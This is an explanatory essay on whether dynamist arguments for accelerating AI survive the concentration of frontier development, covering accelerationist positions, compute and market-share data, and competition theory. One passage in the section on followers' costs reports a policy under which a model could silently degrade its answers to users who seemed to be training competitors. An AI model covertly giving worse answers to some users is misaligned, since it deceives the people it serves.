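# Dynamism and the concentration of frontier AI development

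## What is dynamism, and why does concentrated AI development challenge it?

Dynamism is the view that progress comes from many people trying things without asking permission, competing with one another and dropping what fails. The American journalist Virginia Postrel named the idea in a 1998 book. She called its opposite stasis, a preference for a controlled, planned or unchanging order. Since about 2022, some accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible with few legal restraints, have used dynamist arguments to defend their position.

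The concentration of frontier AI development complicates their case. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable in existence at a given time, and only a handful of firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build such models. These firms have enormous capital and close ties to governments. A theory that values thousands of independent experiments seems a poor fit for an industry with so few leading developers, though how poor depends on what exactly dynamism requires.

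### Dynamism and stasis

In *The Future and Its Enemies*, Postrel argues that the conflict between dynamism and stasis is replacing the one between left and right. Stasists include reactionaries, who want to restore an older order, and technocrats, who accept change as long as experts direct it. *Progress and Its Enemies* (2024) explains that technocrats may favor economic growth, but they want it to follow a known and predictable path.

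In a talk on the book, Postrel used contact lenses to answer Daniel Callahan, a founder of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. Callahan had complained that modern medicine has no limits on its aims, and he wanted a "sustainable medicine" with finite goals. Early glass lenses damaged the eye after two hours. Plastic lenses, invented after the Second World War, could be worn all day, and the problem looked solved. But wearers then wanted lenses they could sleep in, lenses cheap enough to throw away, lenses for astigmatism and, in a few cases, red vampire lenses for Halloween. People wanted something new after each improvement, and because eyes and tastes differ, there was never a perfect lens to plan towards.

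Learning is the central value of dynamism, ahead of novelty or speed. The columnist Ross Douthat called Elon Musk a dynamist, and in *Defending Dynamism and Getting Stuff Done* (2022), Postrel mostly agreed. But she added that dynamism also includes criticism and competition, because not every new idea is good. She told C-SPAN that the title of her book *The Future and Its Enemies* alludes to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* by the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people are free to expose errors.

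### Five features of dynamist rules

Dynamists want rules that let people keep learning. Postrel lists five features of such rules in *The Bonds of Life*, an essay in Reason that she adapted from her book.

1. The rules let individuals and groups act on their own knowledge. When the hairdresser Vidal Sassoon moved to New York in 1966, the state demanded that he pass a test in finger waving and reverse pincurling, the very styles his cuts were meant to replace. He and his customers knew something that the examiners did not.
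2. They apply to simple, generic units that people can combine in many ways. A shipping container holds chainsaws or dolls and goes from ship to train to truck without unpacking. Nobody has to foresee the contents.
3. They permit credible, understandable, lasting and enforceable commitments. The economist Hernando de Soto imagined owning a button machine in Lima, with a friend who has the sales contacts. The two cannot enforce a 60–40 split, so the friend goes into business with a relative, who makes worse buttons.
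4. They protect criticism, competition and feedback. In 1970 Toyota learned that Volkswagen could change the dies on a large press in two hours, half the time Toyota took. Toyota eventually got it down to three minutes, and American carmakers had to rethink their own factories.
5. They provide a framework inside which people can set up more specific rules that compete with one another. One university requires a thesis, another sends its students out to work, and students choose between them.

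The last feature allows for rigid organisations. Postrel writes in Reason that McDonald's may impose the same menu everywhere, as long as there is competition. So secrecy, top-down management and great size in an AI laboratory do not in themselves conflict with dynamism. The conflict arises when a firm becomes safe from challenge, because dynamic systems, in her words, "have no guaranteed or permanent winners". Entrenchment is a lasting advantage of established firms that newcomers cannot overcome by offering something better. Contestability is the degree to which a newcomer could realistically displace the leading firms. The number of sellers does not determine either, so a market with only three may still be contestable.

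### Why many trials find what a planner misses

Postrel's main reason for preferring decentralised trial comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Much of the knowledge needed for a good decision is scattered among the people it affects. This knowledge is slow to acquire and hard to put into words, and it includes tastes as well as facts. A central authority would have to collect it before deciding, and would end up with a summary that lacked the useful detail. The people who have the knowledge can act on it directly. Others copy what works, and those whose attempts fail run out of money or customers, so the whole system can improve without anyone understanding all of it.

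In Alanya, Turkey, for example, overfishing in the 1970s led to fights among fishers over the best spots, and the local cooperative spent more than a decade trying out ways to share them. It arrived at a rotation that spaces the boats so that no net blocks another. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, whose research Postrel draws on, thought that officials could not have written such rules without sending staff to fish there for a long time.

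Even designers with total control over a system can foresee little of what people will do in it. Postrel tells the story of Habitat, an online world that Chip Morningstar and his colleagues built in 1985 for owners of the Commodore 64 home computer. The programmers wrote every rule. They spent weeks on a treasure hunt, but one resident solved it in less than a day, before most players had really started. Other residents found that a machine in one region sold dolls for 75 tokens while a pawn machine elsewhere bought them for 100. By reselling more expensive goods the same way, they multiplied the money supply fivefold overnight. The operators learned that players were better than they were at inventing games players wanted.

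The number of independent attempts also matters, apart from who knows what. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 5% chance of working. If *n* people try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5% for one attempt, about 23% for five and about 92% for fifty. The figures are only an illustration, and they depend heavily on the attempts being independent. Fifty teams with the same training and assumptions may amount to little more than one attempt. A planner therefore cannot get the benefit simply by funding fifty projects, because one committee's sense of what is plausible would screen them all. After the Czech chemist Otto Wichterle lost support for his research on soft contact lenses, he continued it in his kitchen with an Erector set and worked out the method that made them a mass product.

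The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, whom Postrel quotes in Reason, argues that capitalism works as a system of experiments when it spreads investment decisions among many people who gain if they are right, lose if they are wrong, and lack the power to "prevent at least some others from proving them wrong". This condition bears directly on AI, since an industry can meet the requirement about gains and losses without meeting the one about power.

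### Three arguments for going faster

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in May 2022 with a pseudonymous account called Beff Jezos, whose owner Forbes later identified as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist by training. The movement started partly as a revolt against big firms. Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, 2024) traces it to late-night conversations among engineers, many of them employees of large technology companies who felt crushed by bureaucracy.

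*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a quickly assembled list of the movement's basic ideas, makes a dynamist argument and a quite different one from physics. The dynamist argument is that high-variance markets find useful things better than top-down control does. It draws on Fisher's theorem from population genetics, according to which average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. On this view, suppressing variance makes a society easier to steer but worse at adapting. The paper also argues that regulators see only part of a chaotic system and work from crude models of it, and that a hierarchy has no protection when its leaders are corrupt.

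The argument from physics is that the universe favours matter which captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. On this view, life, intelligence and capitalism are products of that tendency, so people should go along with the "will of the universe" and speed it up. The argument applies equally however many firms are involved, and its proponents say it matters little whether the intelligence is biological. It also gives history a direction, which evolution in Postrel's sense lacks. The variance argument is much closer to Postrel's view, but e/acc's supporters seldom discuss its implication that a few similar laboratories using similar methods produce little variance, whether a regulator or the price of chips has kept everyone else out.

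Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), combines a wider range of arguments. In a June 2023 essay, reported by Fortune (2023), he argued that AI companies should be free to build as fast and aggressively as possible, but not to achieve regulatory capture, in which wealthy firms design rules that only they can meet. He also called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, Andreessen (2023) described the market economy as "a discovery machine", wrote that Hayek's knowledge problem overwhelms any centralised economy, and listed both Hayek and Postrel as "patron saints".

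The manifesto does argue for dynamism, but much of its case rests on other claims. Andreessen holds that everything good comes from growth, that slowing AI down will cause deaths, and that liberal democracies need technological strength or they will lose to autocratic rivals. None of these claims requires many developers, and they would support relying on a single state laboratory if it could deliver the cures and the military lead soonest. One of his growth arguments does depend on competition, though he does not present it that way. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators capture only about 2% of the value they create, while the rest goes to everyone else. Innovators keep so little largely because rivals copy them and prices fall, so a firm that nobody could challenge might keep more.

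The political scientist Henry Farrell doubts that much of this comes from Hayek. In *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet* (2023), he counted 113 uses of "we believe" in Andreessen's manifesto and read it as a creed. Hayek had mocked a "religion of the engineers" who trusted in the state. Farrell argues in *What went wrong with the Silicon Valley right* that Silicon Valley has kept the religion but replaced the state with markets and AI. He has a point, since a creed is an odd way to present a theory about learning from mistakes. But the knowledge problem is still real even if Andreessen treats it as an article of faith.

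Rivalry with China has since become more central to the argument. In April 2026 a16z posted *Ben Horowitz: Why Open Source AI Will Determine America's Future*, named for Andreessen's partner. It argues that the Biden administration's preference for closed models locked American innovation away, while American companies and universities adopted models from the Chinese firm DeepSeek, with Chinese values built in. A dynamist can welcome the recommendation of open source, but the reason given would support closed models if secrecy looked like the better way to beat China.

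Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published *My techno-optimism* in November 2023, an essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to Andreessen. Buterin agrees that technology is marvellous and that delaying it does great harm, but he thinks AI is fundamentally different from other technologies and deserves unusual care. He proposes d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration, and "differential" means bringing some technologies forward ahead of others. *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025) also includes "democratic" in the definition. Buterin set out the programme at a d/acc summit in *The d/acc Vision* (2024), and the summit's organisers gave biodefence, computer security, decentralised AI and "public epistemics" as examples. Public epistemics is roughly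 the means by which a society works out what is true.

Of the three positions, d/acc relies most on dynamist reasons, but it also includes a concern about safety that e/acc rejects. It is the only one that treats concentrated power as a central danger whoever holds it. Buterin complained, in a passage Unchained quotes, that both accelerationists and their opponents have too many plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power".

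### How firms build and share AI models

How concentrated AI development is depends partly on who holds the models' weights and the processing power, or compute, needed to train and run them. A modern AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very large set of numbers. Training sets the weights. A computer uses the model to predict, say, the next word of a text, measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats this across an enormous quantity of text. Running the model after training means using the weights, which now stay fixed, to calculate an answer to a user's question. Training a frontier model occupies a vast number of specialised chips for weeks or months. A single answer takes very little compute, but answering millions of people takes a lot.

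Whoever holds a model's weights can run and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, runs the model on its own computers and sells access through an API, an interface that lets customers send requests to the model. The developer sets the price, forbids certain uses and can withdraw the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but usually not the training data or the full training code. Strictly speaking, an open-source model comes with enough code, information about the data and legal rights for others to study and rebuild it, but people often call open-weight models open source too.

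Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so that it acquires some of the same abilities. It gives a newcomer a cheap way to get part of what a leader paid a great deal to discover, but the newcomer still needs a leader to learn from.

### The argument from concentration

With these pieces in place, the challenge to the dynamist accelerationist is short.

1. What makes accelerating AI good is decentralised experiment.
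2. A few firms build frontier AI.
3. Acceleration preserves that concentration or deepens it.
4. So acceleration loses its dynamist justification.

The conclusion does not weaken the arguments for speed based on growth, saved lives and competition with China. An accelerationist who relies entirely on those can deny premise 1 and keep much of Andreessen's manifesto. But he could no longer use the knowledge problem to argue for speed, and he would need another reply to anyone who proposed a government crash programme with the same expected benefits.

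Hardly anyone disputes premise 2 as a description of who trains the largest models, but a dynamist can dispute whether training is the right place to look for experimentation. Thousands of businesses build products on a handful of models, much as thousands of shippers use one design of container, and these businesses are experimenting too. Open weights let people go further and change the model itself. On this view, the argument wrongly assumes that if a few firms build the frontier models, experimentation as a whole must be concentrated. The comparison with containers is imperfect, however, because a supplier can change the terms of its API or start selling what its customers sell, while nobody can revoke a container's dimensions. This matters because Postrel asks for commitments that last. A dynamist may also reply that a few firms are enough, provided that each of them could lose its place.

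Premise 3 is a causal claim, and the one that evidence can do most to test. Andreessen flatly denies it: "Markets prevent monopolies and cartels." If techniques spread and costs fall quickly, fast development will keep threatening the leaders' position, and heavy regulation may protect them instead. If each generation of models costs far more than the last, and companies use current revenue to buy the next generation of chips, fast development will favour the current leaders.

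Someone who grants all three premises can still object that the argument leaves out the alternative to acceleration. Slowing AI down requires an authority with the power to do so, and that authority might be more centralised than the AI industry. A dynamist therefore has to compare acceleration with the available restraints, since every one of them might hinder experimentation even more than acceleration does.

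### Human agency

People disagree about what counts as decentralised experiment. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, proposes a stricter reading than most accelerationists would accept. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Toner (2025) argues that anyone who applies Postrel's idea to AI must make explicit that human agency is a core part of it. She concedes that Postrel does not write about this directly, but infers from the book that Postrel would not celebrate a world in which wealthy corporations create, discover and compete "while most people can't participate". By the same reasoning, a lively economy of AI invention would not count as dynamism if humans were dead or powerless. Without the condition, she adds, the idea leads naturally to e/acc's enthusiasm for entropy.

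On Toner's reading, dynamism depends not only on rivalry but also on how many people can use AI to act on what they know. Fierce competition among five laboratories might therefore not be enough.

It is less clear whether Postrel's framework contains this condition. One reason to think it does is that some of her angriest pages concern people who cannot get started. She reports de Soto's finding that opening a small garment factory in Peru legally took 289 days, 11 permits and 32 times the monthly minimum wage. But those barriers were legal ones. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey, whom *Progress and Its Enemies* discusses alongside Postrel, speaks of "equality of permission", meaning that people may "have a go" wherever they start in the race. No law stops a graduate student from training a frontier model, though she lacks the billions it would cost. On a strict reading, dynamism requires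 only that she be allowed to try, even if she cannot afford to.

Toner's argument seems stronger, at least on Hayek's grounds. Hayek's argument concerns trials that people actually make, and if only a few people can use a permission, it will produce only a few trials. This does not mean that everyone needs their own frontier model. It remains an open question how much participation is enough, and in which part of the industry.

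Toner applies the same framework to people who want to make AI safe. Many of them long assumed that it would be better to have fewer leading projects, ideally just one, because a small group could coordinate as it neared AGI (AI that roughly matches human abilities across the board) and governments would have fewer organisations to watch. She considers this view stasist, along with efforts to keep dangerous technology in few hands and the brief push in 2023 to license the training of frontier models. Workshops she co-organised that August concluded that licensing was not feasible, at least at the time. Her least favourite example of stasism is a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that protecting against some conceivable inventions would require real-time surveillance of the whole world.

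She thinks the dangers are real, and she wants AI policy to prevent a catastrophe, which could end dynamism permanently. But she argues that "if we handle [these dangers] by massively concentrating power, we haven't succeeded." She prefers measures that fit Postrel's rules, such as transparency, whistleblower protection, independent audits and open models (with a narrow exception for frontier releases), though she admits that together they don't solve the problem. The case for a single project is also incomplete, because most of the plans for "victory" that she has heard end with one project building AGI and leave what should happen next to be worked out later.

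## Who builds frontier AI, and why are there so few of them?

A chatbot's answer depends on a chain of industries. Some firms design AI chips and others manufacture them. Cloud companies put the chips into data centres, where developers train models. The developers sell access to these models, and other businesses use them to build applications. Some of these industries have far fewer serious suppliers than others, so AI may be concentrated in chip manufacturing but not in applications such as accounting software.

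### The layers of production

Chip manufacturing is the most concentrated layer. According to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC took 72.5% of worldwide revenue from making chips to other firms' designs in the second quarter of 2026, followed by Samsung with 5.9% and China's SMIC with 5.4%. These figures cover all kinds of chips, including those in phones and televisions, so TSMC's share of AI chips alone may differ. Demand for AI processors helped fill all of TSMC's capacity on two of its most advanced production processes. But TSMC has challengers. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both brought chips from a newer generation of processes to market in early 2026, ahead of TSMC.

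Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei design most of the world's AI chips. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's share at about 65.5% of the computing capacity that these five companies shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Google, the second largest, shipped about a third as much as Nvidia. Capacity is measured in H100 equivalents, each equal to the peak speed of one H100, a chip that Nvidia sold widely in 2023 and 2024. Chip companies do not consistently publish their sales, so these figures are estimates. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, covers the same five companies. In most of its 90% confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

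Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Renting makes entry easier, because a newcomer with enough money does not have to build data centres first. But a cloud company may also compete with the developers that rent from it. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic while selling its own Gemini models to businesses that might otherwise choose Anthropic's Claude.

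Among the companies that train AI models, five stand out for the amount of compute they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for December 2025 of 1.74 million H100 equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The ranges around these estimates are wide. Google DeepMind's runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so it may well have had more compute than OpenAI.

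These figures include the compute that answers customers' requests and add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. That is well under half of the roughly 16 million that were probably in operation at the time, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The leading developers therefore do not yet control most AI computing. Much of the rest probably runs recommendation systems, such as the one behind an Instagram feed, or serves smaller developers and open-weight models.

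Businesses buy access to models mainly from three of the five. In *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) estimated that Anthropic received 40% of American companies' spending on model APIs, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, a total of 88%.

Many more companies supply AI applications than frontier models. Tully and colleagues count at least 50 AI products with annual revenue above $100 million, although some of these are model APIs. They estimate that start-ups took 63% of the $19 billion that companies spent on AI applications in 2025, up from 36% the year before. In coding, GitHub Copilot had an early start and Microsoft's backing, but Cursor, a start-up's code editor, took a significant share of the market by adding features faster. Cursor also let programmers use new models from other developers as soon as they came out, while Copilot depended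 on Microsoft's choice of partners.

This is the kind of challenge dynamists hope for, but the model developers compete at this layer too. About $7.2 billion of the $19 billion went to general assistants, led by ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude for Work and Microsoft Copilot. If the start-ups' 63% includes OpenAI and Anthropic, that figure overstates how open the layer is to newcomers.

### Measuring concentration

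The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) cites the 88% figure as a sign that a handful of firms can set prices and dictate terms to everyone who builds on their models. The article's author, Hrant Kostanyan, has a commercial interest in the point because he is AI governance lead at Reflection, a company that develops open models. He credits the estimate to Menlo Ventures, the venture capital firm that published the report by Tully and colleagues. Menlo also has an interest because it invests in Anthropic, the firm its report ranks first.

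Menlo's estimate comes from a November 2025 survey of 495 American decision-makers, who reported how much of their companies' AI work ran on each model. It therefore leaves out consumers and the rest of the world. Menlo weighted the answers by the scale of each company's use and compared the result with published financial figures where it could. Earlier that year, Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) had put the same three firms' shares at 32%, 25% and 20%, or 77% in all. The 11-point rise within months may reflect real consolidation, but part of it could come from differences between the surveys.

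American antitrust agencies generally measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and five equal firms score 5 × 20² = 2,000. Suppose we know only that three providers have 88% of a market. The index is lowest if the three are equal, with 29.33% each, and countless tiny firms share the rest:

3 × 29.33² ≈ 2,580

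Unequal shares raise the index. With Menlo's estimates, it is 40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770, plus a small amount for the remaining 12%.

The Justice Department's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 Merger Guidelines, calls a market highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) still treats this threshold as current. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. A merger between firms with shares of *a* and *b* percent raises the index by 2*ab*, so Anthropic, with 40% of the market, would trigger the presumption by buying any competitor with more than 1.25%. The guideline concerns mergers and does not make it illegal for a firm to grow large by winning customers.

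Other surveys rank the firms differently. In a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, OpenAI has about 56% of enterprise spending, which alone would contribute 3,136 to the index. So there is more doubt about which firm leads this market than about whether the market exceeds the threshold.

The same calculation gives only a rough comparison of the layers, because the available shares measure different things. Shares for manufacturing and model access are based on revenue, those for design on chips shipped, and those for data centres and training on chips owned or used.

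| Layer | Serious suppliers | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacturing | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel as challengers | about 5,300 (all chips) |
| AI chip design | five, with Nvidia far ahead | about 4,800 (these five only) |
| Data-centre ownership | five | at least 1,150 |
| Frontier training | five | about 2,200 (these five only) |
| Model access | three | at least 2,770 (US enterprises) |
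| Applications | dozens | no estimate |

The figure for data centres assumes that Google owns a quarter of the world's AI compute, as Epoch AI estimates, and that the other four large owners have equal shares. Even if their shares are somewhat unequal, the figure probably stays below 1,800.

The index also doesn't measure how secure the leaders are. Menlo estimates that in 2023 OpenAI had 50% of the enterprise market, Anthropic 12% and Google 7%. Those three shares alone give an index of 2,693, very close to the 2025 figure, although Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI by then.

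### Why so few firms train frontier models

A developer pays for a training run before the model has any customers, and the run costs the same whether the model attracts a thousand users or a billion. A firm with many customers can spread this fixed cost across them, but a newcomer has to find the money first. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski puts the full cost of a new version of a frontier model in the billions of dollars, though he does not explain how he arrived at this estimate.

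OpenAI's spending allows a rough check of Konwinski's figure. The company reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that about half of its compute went to research and development, which would be about $8 billion. In 2024, most research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that was still true in 2025, all of OpenAI's final runs that year cost less than $4 billion. Konwinski's figure is therefore plausible for the whole effort behind a model, but the final run alone may cost much less. The difference matters for entry because a follower can skip many of the failed experiments.

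Frontier AI developers use very large computing clusters. At the end of 2025, xAI's two Colossus data centres in Memphis held about 550,000 H100 equivalents, and Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which houses much of Anthropic's compute, held about 500,000. xAI plans to expand the second Colossus site alone to around 1.4 million. Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI across all companies to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. These figures are outside estimates, but OpenAI has disclosed its data centres' power capacity, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes.

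Even with money, a developer may struggle to get chips and power. The AI chips counted in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* would draw more than 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption, and that excludes the servers and buildings around them. By May 2026 the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% that year, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely causes. A start-up looking for a large cluster has to bid against customers like Anthropic, which by then had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of the first Colossus data centre and part of the second, more than it spent on compute in all of 2025.

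Experienced researchers are scarce too. When Meta tried to catch up in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages. Universities made many of the discoveries behind modern AI, but Konwinski complains that they can hardly get access to the state-of-the-art systems built on them. A scientist who wants to work at the frontier usually has to join one of the leading firms, which makes it harder for other organizations to catch up.

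Successful developers can use their revenue to pay for the next model. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its quarterly spending on compute reportedly rose from about $3 billion in that quarter to $6 billion in the next. Developers can also see from customers' use where a model fails, and so what the next one needs to learn. Outsiders can't easily tell how much this helps, but a newcomer without customers has less to learn from.

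Epoch AI considers a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. Their share would reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. Soon after that, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply, because they would already be using most of it. Continuing to quadruple their compute would then require total capital spending to more than double every year from about $1 trillion. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

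### The cost of leading and the cost of following

A newcomer can enter the field without building the best model. Suppose, for illustration, that a leading training run costs $1 billion today, that this cost grows 2.5-fold each year, and that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. Next year's leading run would cost $2.5 billion, but matching this year's best model would cost about $0.33 billion. The table continues the example, in billions of dollars.

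| Year | Leading run | Reproducing the year 0 model | Matching the previous year's leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| 1 | 2.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 6.25 | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 15.63 | 0.04 | 2.08 |

Matching a fixed level of capability gets cheaper over time, even as leading gets more expensive. But if a firm wants to stay one year behind the frontier, its costs grow 2.5 times a year, just as the leaders' do. By year 3 it pays twice what leading cost at the start. So a business that needs only today's level of capability will soon have many possible suppliers, while a developer that wants to stay close to the leaders will still need billions.

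The cost of leading may rise faster than in the example. Epoch AI finds that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown by a factor of four to five a year, while chips have become about 30% more cost-effective a year. Together, these rates imply that training costs have grown by a factor of roughly 3.1 to 3.8 a year. Epoch has limited data on closed models since early 2025, however. OpenAI's commitment to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, suggests that its total compute spending is growing at a similar rate.

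The threefold fall in followers' costs is harder to check. Better chips alone would lower the cost of repeating the $1 billion run to about $0.77 billion after a year. To reach $0.33 billion, better methods would also have to cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.3.

Distillation is one way to achieve this, but leaders can obstruct it. Konwinski says Anthropic adopted a policy that could silently degrade its model's answers to users who appeared to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it. A follower's costs may therefore depend partly on what the leaders allow.

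### Does scaling make concentration unavoidable?

In his essay *All Watched Over* (July 2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that the technology itself pushes AI towards concentration. Barak is affiliated with Harvard and OpenAI, and he wrote the essay after a discussion with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, though he stresses that the views are his own. He starts with the Californian computer hobbyists of the 1970s, who wanted small, cheap machines to replace the giant computers of companies such as IBM. Their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer.

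AI development is moving toward concentration. Barak points to scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers add compute and data. If more resources keep producing more intelligence, the best systems will need ever larger data centres, and the few organisations that can afford them may capture all the economic value. He worries that this could be the "default path", but says it is not inevitable because people, institutions and legislators can still decide how to trade efficiency and safety against individual autonomy.

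Barak's argument explains the expense of the best model better than it explains why only about five firms build one. Scaling laws relate resources to performance, but the number of firms that can pay for those resources depends on investors, customers and the supply of chips. AI below the frontier may also follow the history of the personal computer, because a model of fixed capability becomes cheaper to reproduce over time.

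The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, offers a rival explanation in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*. It argues that the firms that already control the data, compute and researchers benefit from the belief that bigger is better, and that they have shaped the field's research in ways that serve their interests. In 2023, newcomers such as Stability AI and Inflection AI seemed ready to disrupt the market. Two years later, AI Now found that largely the same few companies dominated it.

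Both explanations could be true. AI Now accepts that researchers got substantial gains from scale around 2012, and a firm with a great deal of compute has good reason to keep looking for methods that use it. If the firms' interests explain much of the trend, public funding for research that needs less compute might open the field to more developers. AI Now also doubted demand, describing the technology as lacking a consistent revenue stream. That doubt looks weaker now that Anthropic's revenue has grown enormously, although revenue growth doesn't show that the company is profitable.

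Among the leading companies, having the most compute has not guaranteed success. Anthropic's cloud bill in 2025 was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's, yet Tully and colleagues put Anthropic well ahead in sales of model access to American companies. Meta owned more AI compute at the end of 2025 than OpenAI rented, but was still trying to catch up the following spring. By then xAI had agreed to rent an entire data centre to its competitor Anthropic.

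## Can competition among a few firms be dynamic enough?

A dynamist can accept that about five firms train frontier models and still defend acceleration. None of Postrel's five rules sets a minimum number of competitors. A dynamist cares that anyone may challenge a leading firm, that customers may leave it, and that it cannot silence its critics. Three firms that keep overtaking one another may make more discoveries than thirty that don't try very hard. Some experiments also cost so much that only a large firm can run them.

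### Postrel on Microsoft

Postrel defended a similar position during the US antitrust case against Microsoft. The federal government, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued the company in May 1998 (Schmalensee 2002, *Lessons from the Microsoft Case*). Before the trial court ruled in April 2000 that Microsoft had broken antitrust law, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson concluded in his findings of fact that it was a monopoly and had hindered innovation. Three days after those findings, Postrel (1999) replied in *What Really Scares Microsoft* that the market was already deciding the future of software outside the courtroom.

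She didn't treat Microsoft's size as evidence of wrongdoing. Windows had won largely because it came with fairly cheap computers, while Apple priced its machines to keep a gross margin of 50%. Many programmers despised Microsoft's products, but consumers wanted low prices and a standard platform. Challengers were already appearing. New companies sold software over the Web, where it didn't matter which operating system a customer had. Linux, an operating system that volunteers wrote for free, had about a third of the server market.

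Postrel was right about the direction. The Web and later the smartphone made Windows much less important, and Linux came to run most of the world's servers. But she thought AOL's purchase of Netscape made it even less likely that Microsoft would dominate Web standards, and within a few years Internet Explorer had more than 90% of the market. It's hard to know how much the lawsuit helped Microsoft's rivals. The Justice Department stopped seeking a break-up in September 2001, as Reason's *Antitrust's Greatest Hits* reports, but the eventual settlement still restricted Microsoft's contracts and made it share technical information with other software companies.

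An essay from the Hoover Institution added that remedies go out of date in such a fast-moving industry. It said, for example, that consumers would hardly benefit from a rule giving Netscape's browser and Lotus's office software equal access to Windows. Both products did fade, though perhaps partly because they never got that access.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because Microsoft's challengers could get around Windows cheaply. Linux's programmers could work on computers they already owned, and a Web start-up could reach customers without building its own operating system. Replacing a frontier model takes billions of dollars, unless customers turn out to be happy with something less capable.

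### Do large firms invent more?

The economist Joseph Schumpeter gave the classic defence of large innovators in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). He thought competition from new products and methods matters much more than competition from rivals who sell the same thing slightly cheaper. Even a firm with no current rival feels this pressure if it expects someone to make its product obsolete. Large firms can pay for research that takes years, and temporary monopoly profits reward them for the risk. The argument fits frontier AI quite well, since a developer that expected rivals to copy its model immediately might never pay for the training run.

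Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist has a weaker reason to invent than an outsider, because its new product replaces its old one. Suppose a monopolist earns $10 million a year from its existing product, and a new product would earn $15 million a year but make the old one worthless. The monopolist would gain only $5 million a year by launching it, while an outsider would gain the full $15 million. If development costs the equivalent of $8 million a year, only the outsider has reason to go ahead.

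Microsoft may have made this mistake with search advertising. In 2000 it had a service called Keywords, which combined Web search with advertising before Google did. Executives closed it after two months, partly because they feared it would take revenue from other products, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Truth on the Market's *Ghosts of Antitrust Past* (2020).

However, Arrow assumes that the monopolist is safe from challengers. A monopolist that expects an outsider to launch the new product anyway will lose the old $10 million whatever it does, so it has the full $15 million to gain by launching first. A dynamist can therefore accept Arrow's reasoning and still tolerate large firms, if those firms face a real threat of replacement.

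AI offers an example of both arguments. Researchers at Google, a very large firm with money for speculative work, published the transformer in 2017, and the leading language models still build on this design. But OpenAI, which had no search business to protect, was the first to turn the transformer into a hugely popular chatbot.

Philippe Aghion, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Competition and Innovation* (2005) that more competition encourages invention up to a point and then discourages it. They studied 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. They measured invention by the firms' American patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and competition by profit margins, assuming that thinner margins mean more competition. Invention peaked where firms kept about 5% of their sales as profit after paying for capital.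 Because inventions can also change margins, the researchers used events such as Margaret Thatcher's privatisations and the European single market to isolate the effect of competition.

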